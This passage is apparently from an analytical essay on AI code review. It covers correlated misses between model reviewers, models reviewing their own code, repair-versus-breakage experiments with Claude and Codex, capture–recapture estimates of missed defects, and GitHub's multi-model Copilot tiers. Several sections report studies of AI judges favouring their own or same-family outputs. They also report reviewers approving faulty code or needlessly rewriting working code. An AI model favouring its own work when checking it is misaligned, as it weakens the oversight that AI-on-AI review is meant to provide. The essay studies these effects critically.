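Dong did find some outside support. Richter and Papadakis had separately named twelve tasks in one of the two collections as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Eleven of those twelve are among the 56 tasks that Haiku got wrong after passing the visible tests, even though the 56 make up only about a tenth of all the tasks. The raters had called nine of the eleven undetermined.

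Dong also clarified the descriptions of 32 selected defects. Correct diagnoses rose by nine, and the gains occurred only where the added rule agreed with the hidden tests. The p-value was .0625 with the task as the unit of analysis, and models again judged the outcome.

These cases differ from Zietsman's, where the rule on reserve fuel exists whether or not the code mentions it. If a description leaves a result open, the hidden test may be the only thing that defines the "right" answer, and a reviewer that flags nothing has arguably made no mistake. Counting such cases as misses raises the joint miss rate of every pair and makes the choice of base model look less important than it may be for real defects.

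### Specifications before reviewers

Zietsman concludes that teams should write executable specifications before they add AI reviewers. His argument runs as follows.

1. A reviewer with no specification can only compare the code with itself, not with what its author or users intended.
2. Models with similar training have similar gaps, so a second reviewer from the same family adds little.
3. A reviewer from another family has partly different gaps, but it still has no statement of the intention.
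4. Tests written from the intention supply that statement, and their verdict doesn't depend on what any model has learned.

Automated tests would then check behaviour, and AI reviewers would focus on structural problems that no rule covers, such as a half-finished move from one design to another.

The argument's first step is too strong. In Zietsman's third experiment, the four reviewers caught the bug in 57 of 100 readings without any specification, partly because they knew some of the conventions from training. Training therefore gives a reviewer an incomplete outside reference. The argument is more convincing for a company's internal rules, which no public training data contain. Zietsman acknowledges that a public experiment cannot test that case, because a published rule would no longer be internal.

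The main objection is that tests catch only what someone thought to specify. A developer who doesn't know the rule on diagnosis codes will not write a test for it. Zietsman wrote his tests to target known bugs, and he concedes that this gave them an unfair advantage. Their perfect score therefore shows that a test for a bug catches that bug, but not how many bugs a team's own specifications would catch.

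matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, is open about the same problem. He wrote a program that generates random tests for a text-matching library, and it found the bug he was after. He calls this a very weak argument for random testing, since he knew the bug in advance, but he gives some weight to a second bug that the program found first. Zietsman's experiments had no equivalent of that second bug.

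Even a mathematical proof covers only the properties that someone states. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests of lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. In 105 million executions, the program's own code had none of the memory errors tested for. The tests did find two bugs, and jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) notes that both were outside what the proofs covered.

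Reviewers without a specification can find problems that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's benchmark runs turned up 316 distinct bugs beyond the 21 the researchers were looking for. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known to maintainers, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A language model verified the findings. These results count against Zietsman's proposal to confine AI reviewers to questions of structure, but not against writing specifications first.

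Zietsman also argues that specifications now take little enough effort to write routinely, because models can draft them for people to check. Their usefulness depends heavily on what the model drafts them from. @IT's *「仕様書がない」のにテストをどう作る*, an article on replacing old systems that lack accurate documents, warns that tests a model derives from existing code treat the code's current behaviour as correct, including any bugs. The same model may find those bugs if someone instead asks it for inputs that could cause trouble.

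Testing can make a model's guesses about the rules easier to check. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers rules from both code and documentation, then searches for inputs that break them, and 56% of its bug reports were valid. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system that writes the inferred rules into the code as assertions and directs a fuzzer to violate them. This system reportedly found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI agents on two benchmarks. Neither method guarantees that the inferred rule is the intended one. @IT recommends recording whether each expected result came from the old system, from the business or from an AI reading the code, so that people know which to trust when the results disagree.

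## When the model that wrote the code also reviews it

A model that does not apply a rule when it writes code may also miss the violation when it reviews that code. This problem differs from two reviewers missing the same defect because it depends on whether the model misses the kinds of defects it tends to introduce.

### Two different correlations

For a given programming task, let w be the chance that the writer makes a mistake, and θ the chance that the reviewer misses that mistake. The argument for two reviewers carries over:

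share of tasks on which a mistake gets through = mean(w)·mean(θ) + Cov(w, θ)

Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy. The writer makes a mistake on 40% of the hard tasks and 10% of the easy ones, or 25% overall. The reviewer would miss 60% of mistakes on hard tasks and 20% on easy ones, which averages 40% over all tasks. If the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the writer's mistakes, a mistake would get through on 10% of tasks. Because both do worse on hard tasks, a mistake gets through on 13%, and the reviewer misses 52% of the mistakes the writer actually makes. If the reviewer instead missed 20% of mistakes on hard tasks and 60% on easy ones, a mistake would get through on 7% of tasks, and the reviewer would miss 28% of the writer's mistakes.

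Two reviewers can miss the same defects, and a model can miss defects in code it wrote, but either problem can occur without the other. If Claude writes the code and two products built on one GPT model review it, the reviewers may share many misses, though neither is especially likely to miss Claude's mistakes. If Claude and a GPT model both review Claude's code, their misses may overlap little, but Claude may still review its own code poorly.

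As with pairs of reviewers, a positive covariance doesn't prove that sharing a model is the cause. In a better test, two models each write a set of drafts, and each reviews both sets. This shows whether each model does worse on its own drafts than its general strength as a reviewer would predict.

### Four pairings of Claude and Codex

Zuodong Xiang and colleagues used this design in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, with 116 medium and hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. The two systems were Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex. Switching systems therefore changed the model, vendor and surrounding software together.

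Each of the two systems wrote a solution to every task, then reviewed both sets of drafts at high effort. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, but not which system had written it, and could not run the code. It had to return the original program if it was correct, or a corrected version if not, and did not report defects. Hidden tests determined whether the returned program worked.

| Writer | Drafts that pass | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
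|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) |
| Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 98 (84.5%) |

Reviews by Claude and by Codex both improved Codex's drafts (adjusted p = .001 for Claude and .022 for Codex). Codex's reviews made Claude's drafts worse (p = .046), and Claude's reviews of its own drafts left their pass rate unchanged.

After review, the number of passing programs differed by reviewer but not by writer. Claude and Codex each ended with 202 of their 232 programs passing, although Codex's drafts had started 23 behind. Of the 232 programs each model reviewed, 210 passed after Claude's review and 194 after Codex's. Same-model pairs finished with 204 passes and cross-model pairs with 200, so there is no sign of a large same-model penalty in the final programs.

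A reviewer could have achieved much of this by solving the problem again. Claude's reviews brought both sets of drafts to roughly the 91.4% that Claude scored on its own first attempts. Claude failed only ten tasks on those attempts, so it had already solved at least 23 of the 33 tasks that Codex failed. Having a draft to work on did help Codex, whose reviews brought both sets to about 83–84%, compared with 71.6% for its own first attempts.

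### Repairs and breakages

The pass rates combine two effects, because a reviewer can repair a failed draft or break a working one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

In total, the cross-model pairs repaired 29 of 43 failed drafts and the same-model pairs repaired 24. But the cross-model pairs also broke 18 of 189 working drafts, twice as many as the same-model pairs. The same-model pairs ended with slightly more passes only because they broke fewer working drafts.

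Codex caused most of the cases in which review broke a working draft, and a preference for its own code is only one possible reason. Its own 83 working drafts were all for problems it had just solved, while Claude's 106 included at least 23 for problems on which Codex had failed. Codex may not have been able to solve those problems, so its "corrections" could easily have introduced its own mistakes. The researchers released the results for each task, so others could check whether the 13 broken drafts are concentrated among those problems.

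The instructions may also have encouraged needless changes. They covered inefficiencies as well as bugs, and required the reviewer to output a program even when nothing was wrong. In one case, Codex replaced Claude's working method for finding medians with a different data structure, and the new version failed. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticise correct code. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether to intervene before it writes anything.

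They also suggest that Codex tends to start again while Claude makes local repairs, but they did not measure how often either happened. They give an example of a careful repair by Claude, but their table lists it as a repair Codex made to its own draft.

### What ten failed drafts can show

Reviewer strength explains much of the pattern in the repairs. Claude, the stronger writer, repaired 79% of Codex's failed drafts, while Codex repaired 64% of its own. The researchers cite earlier work by Olausson and colleagues, who found that repair helps most when a stronger model works on a weaker model's code.

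Strength doesn't explain all of the results, though. If Claude's 15-point advantage also applied to its own ten failed drafts, it should have repaired one or two more of them than Codex did, but each model repaired three. Either a same-model penalty or chance could explain the shortfall.

Three repairs in only ten failed drafts are compatible with a true repair rate from 7% to 65% (an exact 95% interval), so Claude could be considerably worse or considerably better than Codex at repairing Claude's mistakes. Even the difference on Codex's drafts is uncertain. If Claude repaired all 21 of the drafts that Codex repaired, plus five more, an exact test of the difference would give p = .0625. Any smaller overlap would weaken the evidence. The experiment ran each pairing only once, so it doesn't measure how much the counts would vary between runs.

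In at least one repair, Claude removed formatting marks around a Codex solution because they had prevented the test program from reading it. This repair did not involve finding a defect in the logic.

Failing to repair a draft is also not quite the same as missing its defect. A reviewer at a merge gate may report a defect without knowing how to fix it. Similarly, a reviewer that needlessly rewrites working code might have raised a false positive if asked for a report, but nobody tested this. The experiment is better evidence about whose version of a program to keep than about which defects a reviewer would report.

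### Evidence for a penalty in other tasks

In larger experiments on other kinds of task, models do judge their own answers poorly. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models solve problems in logic, mathematics and general knowledge, then judge whether their own and each other's answers were right. Their main comparison covered 21 models from four open families. Stronger models accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer from other families.

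The researchers also measured how much a verifier, the model that checks the answers, would help. They took the share of accepted answers that were right and subtracted the share of all answers that were right. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when the two models came from different families. The gain also fell as the wording of the two models' solutions became more similar, which the researchers measured by comparing numerical representations of the text.

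Some of this difference may come from ability. If a model is right 90% of the time, checking its answers can add at most 10 percentage points. A strong model that checks itself therefore has less room to help than one that checks a range of models, including weaker ones. Weaker models' errors may also be easier to spot.

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-checking, which is that some models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Xiang and colleagues suspect something similar with Claude, which took 86 seconds per draft while Codex took 39. A second check by the same model would then find little because the model had already removed the errors it could find.

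They label a base model and a version of it that a developer has trained further as two different families. In the comparisons that include base models, a "cross-family" pair can therefore share a base.

Related research examines self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favouring its own output over text from other models or people. The model need not recognise the text as its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. This is closer to the case of two products that share a base model, but it concerns quality scores, not missed defects.

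*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) included short Python programs that could be tested for correctness. Models that wrote better code also judged code better, with a correlation of 0.90 across models. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the alternative was right, the model still preferred its own roughly 50–75% of the time.

The judge had already got all of these problems wrong, so their difficulty could produce the same result without any favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this by comparing such judgments with similar ones in which none of the answers came from the judge. Across reproductions of four earlier papers, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, but much less than the original figures suggested. An experiment on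 code review needs the same control, with a second model reviewing the same failed drafts.

### Same-product review on GitHub

Reviews by the product that wrote the code are already common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests (proposed code changes) in public GitHub records that one AI product had written and the same or another AI product had reviewed. The same product reviewed 208,145 of them and a different product reviewed 45,269, with 4,773 counted in both groups because they had both kinds of review. Quarterly counts rose from fewer than 100 at the start of 2025 to more than 80,000 by the third quarter.

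How often an AI tool reviews its own code depends heavily on the product. Of the reviewed changes that each had written, Copilot reviewed 95.7% and Claude Code reviewed 0.5%.

To see whether reviewers treat their own product's code differently, the researchers compared the average number of comments per change.

| Reviewer | On other products' code | On its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
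| Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four reviewers left more comments on average on their own product's code than on other code, which would be unexpected if they simply approved it. But most changes in the two groups received similar numbers of comments, and a minority of same-product changes with very many comments raised the averages. The groups also differed in change size, programming language and project, so the gap can't be attributed to who wrote the code.

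The study did not measure missed defects. It had no list of defects in the changes, and it did not check whether the comments were right or compare approval rates or tone. Besides comment counts, it measured the time to first review and the categories that one reviewer, CodeRabbit, assigned to its own comments. *AI Reviews AI*, a blog post about the study, calls the difference in comments "same-product bias", but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb make no such claim.

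Public records also rarely show which model a product was running. The researchers say that their data therefore cannot establish whether AI writers and reviewers fail on the same code. They propose planting known defects in realistic changes and giving those changes to reviewers that use the writer's model, a related model or an independent model.

### Failing to look, and looking without seeing

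Vagabond Research informally tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex 5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The five models seldom pointed out failures that they could explain when asked, which may be one reason models approve their own faulty code.

One task was a program that runs scheduled jobs. If a company runs two copies of it, every job runs twice, so customers may get duplicate emails or charges. Four of the five models never raised this in their reviews, and the fifth raised it 8% of the time. When asked what would happen with two copies running, all five explained the problem every time. The models had apparently reviewed the program without considering that a company might run more than one copy.

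If the model misses such defects because it doesn't look for them, a better question could fix that without a new model, much as one added sentence raised recall in Dong's experiment. A different model might also help where models tend to raise different problems. Codex 5.3 raised synchronized client retries in 63% of its reviews, and Opus 4.6 in 4%. But each model reviewed only its own code, so these figures don't show what Codex would have found in Opus's programs. For the scheduled jobs, all five models had nearly the same gap, so mixing them would probably have helped little.

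The test is only suggestive, because its author chose both the failures and the leading questions about them. The reviews also took place in the same session that produced the code, though Song's experiment gives little reason to think a fresh session would have changed much.

In the test, at least one review missed a defect in code that it discussed. The function loaded an entire database table into memory before writing any of it to a file, but the review praised the code for reading one row at a time.

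Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026), in *Articulate but Wrong*, found the same kind of mistake in a more controlled setting. They had eleven models convert short Python 2 programs to Python 3. In a separate call, they asked each model whether its conversion preserved the program's behaviour, without telling it that the conversion was its own. Among programs chosen because a conversion could easily change their results, tests found 262 faulty conversions, of which the models approved 83 (32%).

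Many of the faults involved division. In Python 2, dividing the integer 5 by 2 gives 2, but in Python 3 it gives 2.5. One model correctly described this difference in its review, but then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged because both programs used the same division sign. Asking this reviewer to consider division would not have helped, since it had already done so.

The risk varied greatly between models. One approved all its faulty conversions, while six approved none, according to the paper's table (its text gives five). Three models accounted for 70 of the 83 wrong approvals. However, a model could also approve no faulty conversions by rejecting every conversion.

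Reddy and colleagues did not have any model review another's conversions, so the 32% does not measure a same-model penalty. Their other results give some reason to expect that a different model would miss some of the same defects. The models tended to fail on the same programs, with an average correlation of 0.52 between their failure rates, and at least eight of the eleven failed on a small group of division problems. A model that makes a mistake in its own conversion may well approve the same mistake in another model's.

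## How far reviewers' findings overlap on real code

A team reviewing its own changes can't count misses against planted errors or hidden tests. Three 2026 studies compared what different models found in code without planted errors, and all three report little overlap. Whether this shows that the models miss different defects depends largely on where each study got its list of defects.

### Changes that human reviewers asked for

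*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In 500 of them, human reviewers had asked for substantial changes, an average of 1.9 per pull request, or about 950 in all. The other 500 are controls with no such requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the requests from the discussions and commit messages, and two graduate students checked each pull request. The researchers removed pull requests in which a later fix suggested that the human reviewers had missed a problem.

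Because the list comes from people, it can include problems that every model missed. But only 31.8% of the requests concern what the code does. The rest concern how easy the code is to maintain, so a "miss" is often a failure to make the same suggestion as one particular person. If a model reports a real defect that no human noticed, the report counts as a false positive.

The models came from five developers:

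- OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- DeepSeek's R1 and V3
- several of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models

All date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each found 23–26% of the requested changes with the best review tool tested, and 40–51% of those that concerned what the code does.

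Five runs of one model shared only 27 correct findings, and a set of different models shared 36. Zeng and colleagues conclude that detection is unstable and partly due to chance. The two counts don't show whether different models agree more than repeated runs do, because the number of findings common to all reviews depends on each reviewer's recall and can't rise as reviews are added. A fair comparison needs the same number of reviews in each group, with equal recall.

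Of the 950 requested changes, 27 were found by all five runs, far more than chance would produce. If each run had a 25.5% chance of finding each change, which was DeepSeek-R1's recall, five independent runs would all find about 0.1% of the changes, or one of the 950. The observed 27 is still a small number because recall is low.

The researchers also tested whether merging reviews helps. They gave several reviews of the same pull request to a model, which combined them into one report and dropped points it judged wrong. The table shows the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The precision figures and the single-review row are arithmetic from the reported gains.)

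| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 13.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Ten reviews by the same model, merged | 30.4% | 17.1% | 21.9% |

Recall more than doubled when one model read the code ten times, and precision stayed almost the same. If each reading had been equally likely to find any of the requested changes, ten readings would have found about 78% of them. They found fewer, which may be partly because the merging step can drop correct findings along with wrong ones.

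Zeng and colleagues report that merging reviews by different models also raised F1 substantially. But the other models differ from Flash in ability, so comparing mixed-model with single-model merging would not isolate the effect of mixing. In their cost comparison, merging five reviews by the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the best result, raising F1 from 19.4% to 23.8%. Merging five Flash reviews gave an F1 of 20.5%, which was better than a single Pro review and cost less. The gains became small after five reviews.

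A study that adds a second model and finds more defects therefore needs a control in which the first model reads the code again. The other two studies have no such control.

### One team's reviews over two months

Stone's *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (2026) analysed reviews from one software team between April and June 2026. Two to four models reviewed each piece of work separately, and a person then decided which findings were real. The 18 pieces of work, mostly code with a few design documents, had 154 confirmed issues in total. The reviewers were eight model versions from five providers: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max. Each reviewer wrote a report, then revised it after a prompt to be more critical.

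Seven of the eight versions found 47–64% of the confirmed issues in the work they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 found 15%. Of the 154 issues, 87 (56.5%) were found by only one model, 43 by two, 10 by three and 14 by four. The median Jaccard overlap between pairs of models was about 37%. Stone takes this as a sign that different providers have different blind spots.

But repeated reviews by one model can also produce many findings that appear only once. In Dong's experiment, eight readings by Terra flagged 33 defective functions at least once, and 17 of those (52%) exactly once. The code and the number of readings differ too much to say which group of reviewers overlapped more. Still, a large share of one-off findings doesn't prove that the reviewers have different weaknesses.

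The findings of the two models in a pair also overlap about as much as those of independent reviewers with moderate recall would. The last column below estimates the overlap from each model's recall, assuming that misses are independent. The estimate is rough because Stone measured recall over everything a model had reviewed, not only the work that both models in a pair had reviewed.

| Pair | Shared findings / all findings | Overlap | Overlap if misses were independent |
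|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 27 / 76 | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max | 30 / 67 | 45% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-max | 18 / 56 | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | 17 / 48 | 35% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.7 | 15 / 38 | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 10 / 34 | 29% | 42% |

These pairs are less independent than they look. They appear close to independent partly because the list of issues comes overwhelmingly from the models' own findings.

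Stone also estimates that a panel finds 33.6% of the listed issues with one provider, 57.1% with two and 74.6% with three, averaged over all choices of provider. These figures exaggerate what a second reviewer adds, because each provider's coverage is a share of all 154 issues, including those in work it never reviewed. Kimi, for example, found 47 of the 100 issues in the work it read, but its coverage is calculated as 47 out of 154. Part of the second provider's apparent gain therefore comes from work that the first provider never reviewed.

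The team never had one model review the same code twice under identical conditions, and Stone acknowledges that the data can't show how much repeated reviews vary. The paper still recommends using different providers over repeating a review with the same model, on the grounds that a second review by the same model adds less. That may be true, but these data can't establish it. The team also switched to each new model version as it came out, so no two versions from one family reviewed the same work, and the data can't show what effect a shared base model has.

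A Claude model drafted the lists of confirmed issues, though Claude models were also among the reviewers. A maintainer checked the drafts but compared only some of the findings with the source code. An Opus model had written some of the code that Opus later reviewed. In those reviews, Opus missed some defects that other model families caught, and caught six that no other reviewer did. Stone treats the direction of any bias as unknown and doesn't rank the models, apart from placing Gemini last.

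### One issue in 121

In November 2026, Echo, a software security company, published a comparison of three models from different vendors: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Each model searched the same two Java libraries and one JavaScript package for vulnerabilities. Echo used the same search framework and validation process for all three, so the model and the vendor varied together. Echo's press release, carried in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

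Low recall alone can produce such a split. Suppose the code contained 288 real issues and each model independently found one in six. On average, exactly one model would find 100 issues, exactly two would find 20, and all three would find 1.3. All three would miss the other 167. So "one in 121" is not, by itself, a sign of unusual differences between models. The example doesn't show that Echo's models were independent, because many of the 121 issues may not be real and the models differed in how much they found.

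According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo tested only the findings that the models had rated High or Critical. Automated exploits worked on 42 of these 55, though Echo warns that some of the 42 may be duplicates. It did not test the other 66 of the 121 findings, which were rated Medium or Low, and the projects' maintainers had not confirmed any of them. GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits for all three models' findings, according to *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026). A real flaw could therefore fail the test because GLM-5.3 could not exploit it.

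When findings haven't been confirmed as real bugs, two reviewers' findings can overlap very little even if the reviewers miss the same bugs. Suppose both find the same ten real bugs, and each also reports 20 different false positives. They share only 10 of 50 distinct findings, or 20%, although they miss exactly the same bugs.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign that a finding was real. The three models first raised 446 findings. All three flagged eight of these, and only one of the eight remained after filtering. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, says that the filtering removed repeated reports, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives.

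Models that can recognise the same defects can still miss different ones, depending on which code they open and what they look for. For example, only Mythos reported that a certain 512-byte input to an archive package could crash a program. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it but was searching for a different kind of attack. Another run of GLM-5.3 might have opened the file.

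The models also searched for different lengths of time. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 24 minutes over the three projects, GLM-5.3 took 174 and Mythos took 198. They disagreed about what was worth reporting, too. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw Critical and Mythos rated it High, but GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed it as documented behaviour.

Saggie says that running another model on the same code will very likely reveal bugs that the first one missed. Earlier evidence makes that plausible, but the PROBE experiment showed that running the same model again can also reveal missed bugs. Echo ran each model once per project, so its data can't show whether a second model adds more than a second run of the first. The company also sells a service that searches code with several models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

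### Defects that nobody found

The three studies can be compared by who supplied the list of defects and whether any model read the same code more than once.

| | Source of the list | Repeated readings by one model | Can the list include a defect that every model missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | requests by human reviewers | yes | yes |
| Stone | almost entirely the models' findings, checked by a person | no | rarely, if ever |
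| Echo | the models' findings, partly tested | no | no |

If the list of defects is the union of what the reviewers found, it leaves out every defect that all of them missed. Leaving these out lowers the total and can also reverse the apparent relationship between two reviewers' misses.

In Song's experiment with planted errors, Opus caught 56 of the 150, GPT-5.4 caught 64, and 35 were caught by both. If nobody had known about the planted errors, the list would have contained only the 85 that at least one model caught, leaving out the 65 that both missed.

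| | All 150 planted errors | Only the 85 that either model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of Opus | 37% | 66% |
| Recall of GPT-5.4 | 43% | 75% |
| Both miss | 65 | 0 |
| Both miss, if independent | 54 | 7 |
| Jaccard overlap | 41% | 41% |
| Phi | 0.31 | −0.41 |

Both columns use the same reports. With the full list, the two models miss the same errors more often than chance would predict, but with the shorter list, each appears to catch exactly the errors the other misses. Jaccard overlap, which ignores joint misses, is the same for both lists.

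A third or fourth reviewer reduces this problem by adding some of the defects that the first two missed. Stone's lists benefit from this to different degrees. The work that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both reviewed had at most 36 confirmed issues, and together they found 34. So at most two listed issues were missed by both, whereas independence would predict about six. This is the only pair in the earlier table whose overlap is well below the independence figure, and a likely reason is how the team compiled its list.

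Issues missing from the list also change the overlap expected for the other pairs. If the list contains three quarters of the real issues, each model's true recall is a quarter lower than reported, and the overlap expected from independent reviewers falls from 31–42% to 21–29% across the six pairs. Five of the six observed overlaps would then be clearly higher than expected and the sixth about equal, which would suggest that the models' misses are positively correlated.

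The three-quarters figure is only an assumption, but the list was certainly incomplete. Stone says that severe defects got through multiple rounds of review by several models and that some code defects reached production.

### Estimating what two reviews left behind

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how many defects two reviews have missed. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections, in which several people read a document or program separately. The overlap between their lists of defects gives an estimate of how many remain, which helps a team decide whether to inspect again.

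For two reviewers, A and B, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Count the defects that A found, the defects that B found, and the defects that both found.
2. Divide the number that both found by the number that B found. If the reviewers' misses are independent, this share estimates A's recall.
3. Divide the number that A found by that estimate of A's recall. The result is the estimated total.

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

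For Song's cross-model pair, the estimate is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors, but the true number was 150. The two models had found 85, so a team relying on this estimate would think about 17 remained, when 65 did.

The estimate goes wrong in the second step. Opus caught 35 of the 64 errors that GPT-5.4 caught, or 55%, but only 37% of all the errors. Errors that one model catches tend to be easy ones, which the other model is also more likely to catch, so Opus's catch rate on them overstates its catch rate on all errors.

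The size of the mistake follows from the covariance between the two reviewers' miss probabilities. The chance that both catch a defect is the product of their recalls plus the same covariance that appears in the joint miss rate. With rA and rB for the two recalls, and ignoring random variation, this gives

estimated total / true total = rA·rB / (rA·rB + Cov(θA, θB))

The estimate is right on average if the covariance is zero and there are many defects. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high.

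Using one model twice gives an especially misleading estimate because the model's covariance with itself is never negative. For Song's two Opus readings, the formula gives about 71 or 77 errors, depending on which runs Song paired. The two readings together had found 64, so the estimate leaves 7 to 13 unfound, when the true number was 86. If a reviewer gives the same report every time, the estimate equals the number already found, so no errors appear to remain. If a shared base model makes two products miss the same defects, it will also make the estimate of what they missed too low.

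False positives usually have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If Opus and GPT-5.4 had each reported 20 false positives that the other didn't, and the team had counted them as real, the estimate would have risen from 102 to 76 × 84 / 35, or about 182. The two errors may not cancel out, so someone who applied the formula to Echo's mostly unconfirmed findings could not tell whether the answer was too high or too low.

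The method is more useful when a person has confirmed the findings, as in Stone's data. In the work they both reviewed, GPT-5.5 and Kimi found 76 issues in total, including 27 that both found. Unless one model found far more of the remaining 49 than the other, the formula gives a total of roughly 95 to 98. Both models would then have missed about 20 issues, or more if their misses were positively correlated. A high estimate based on confirmed findings is a good reason to look again, but a low one is weak evidence that few issues remain, particularly if both lists came from the same model.

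## Stacked reviewers as a merge gate: GitHub Copilot and the ways of combining reports

When several reviewers report on one change, a team needs a rule for turning their reports into a decision. GitHub rebuilt its Copilot reviewer in late 2026 so that several AI reviewers read each change separately and Copilot merges their findings into one review. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* describes three tiers of the service, and Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reprints GitHub's description of the models.

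| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | four GPT-5.6 Luna | three GPT-6.1 Sol | four GPT-6.1 Sol, two Claude Opus 5.5, two of a third model |
| How Copilot combines findings | a vote | GPT-6 Astra checks them | another reviewer checks them |
| Issues caught (GitHub's estimate) | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | just over one | just over one | about two |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
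| Median time | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

(The last two Max reviewers are deduced from its total of eight reviewers and three models.) In Balanced, 75% of comments pointed to real issues, the highest share of the three tiers. Help Net Security gives no figure for the other two.

Lite and Balanced each run one model several times, so only Max mixes models. Max also makes five more readings than Balanced, so the six-point difference in issues caught doesn't measure the effect of mixing alone. The tiers may not have reviewed comparable code either, because GitHub tried Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft.

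According to Morph's *GitHub Copilot Code Review* (2026), which predates the new tiers, Copilot leaves comments but never approves or rejects a change. A team that wants to use it as a merge gate must decide which comments block a merge.

### Two models against one at the same price

GitHub tested mixing more directly on ReviewBench, its benchmark for review tools. The benchmark contains 219 pull requests from 187 public repositories in 19 programming languages, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). In *ReviewBench*, Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) call the pull requests representative of GitHub, though they gave extra weight to larger ones.

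GitHub compiled its list of defects from the findings of human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It merged duplicate findings and assessed them all against one rubric. The list can therefore include defects that every AI reviewer missed, which Echo's list could not. It still lacks any defect that all four sources missed, and it may over-represent defects that AI models can find, because models helped compile it.

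At a budget of $3 per review, the best setup using one model caught 61.3% of critical bugs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2%, or about an eighth fewer misses. With the same budget, the single model could apparently do repeated readings. Stone's and Echo's comparisons didn't control for budget in this way. Because the two models come from different vendors, the result doesn't show what happens when two products share a base model.

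Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs the two percentages are based on or give a margin of error. Tools that enter the public leaderboard go through all 219 changes three times, but GitHub may have done something else for this experiment. The number of critical bugs also matters. If there were 100, the gap would be about five bugs. If the mixed setup caught ten that the single model missed, and the single model caught five that the mixed setup missed, an exact test would give p = .30, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

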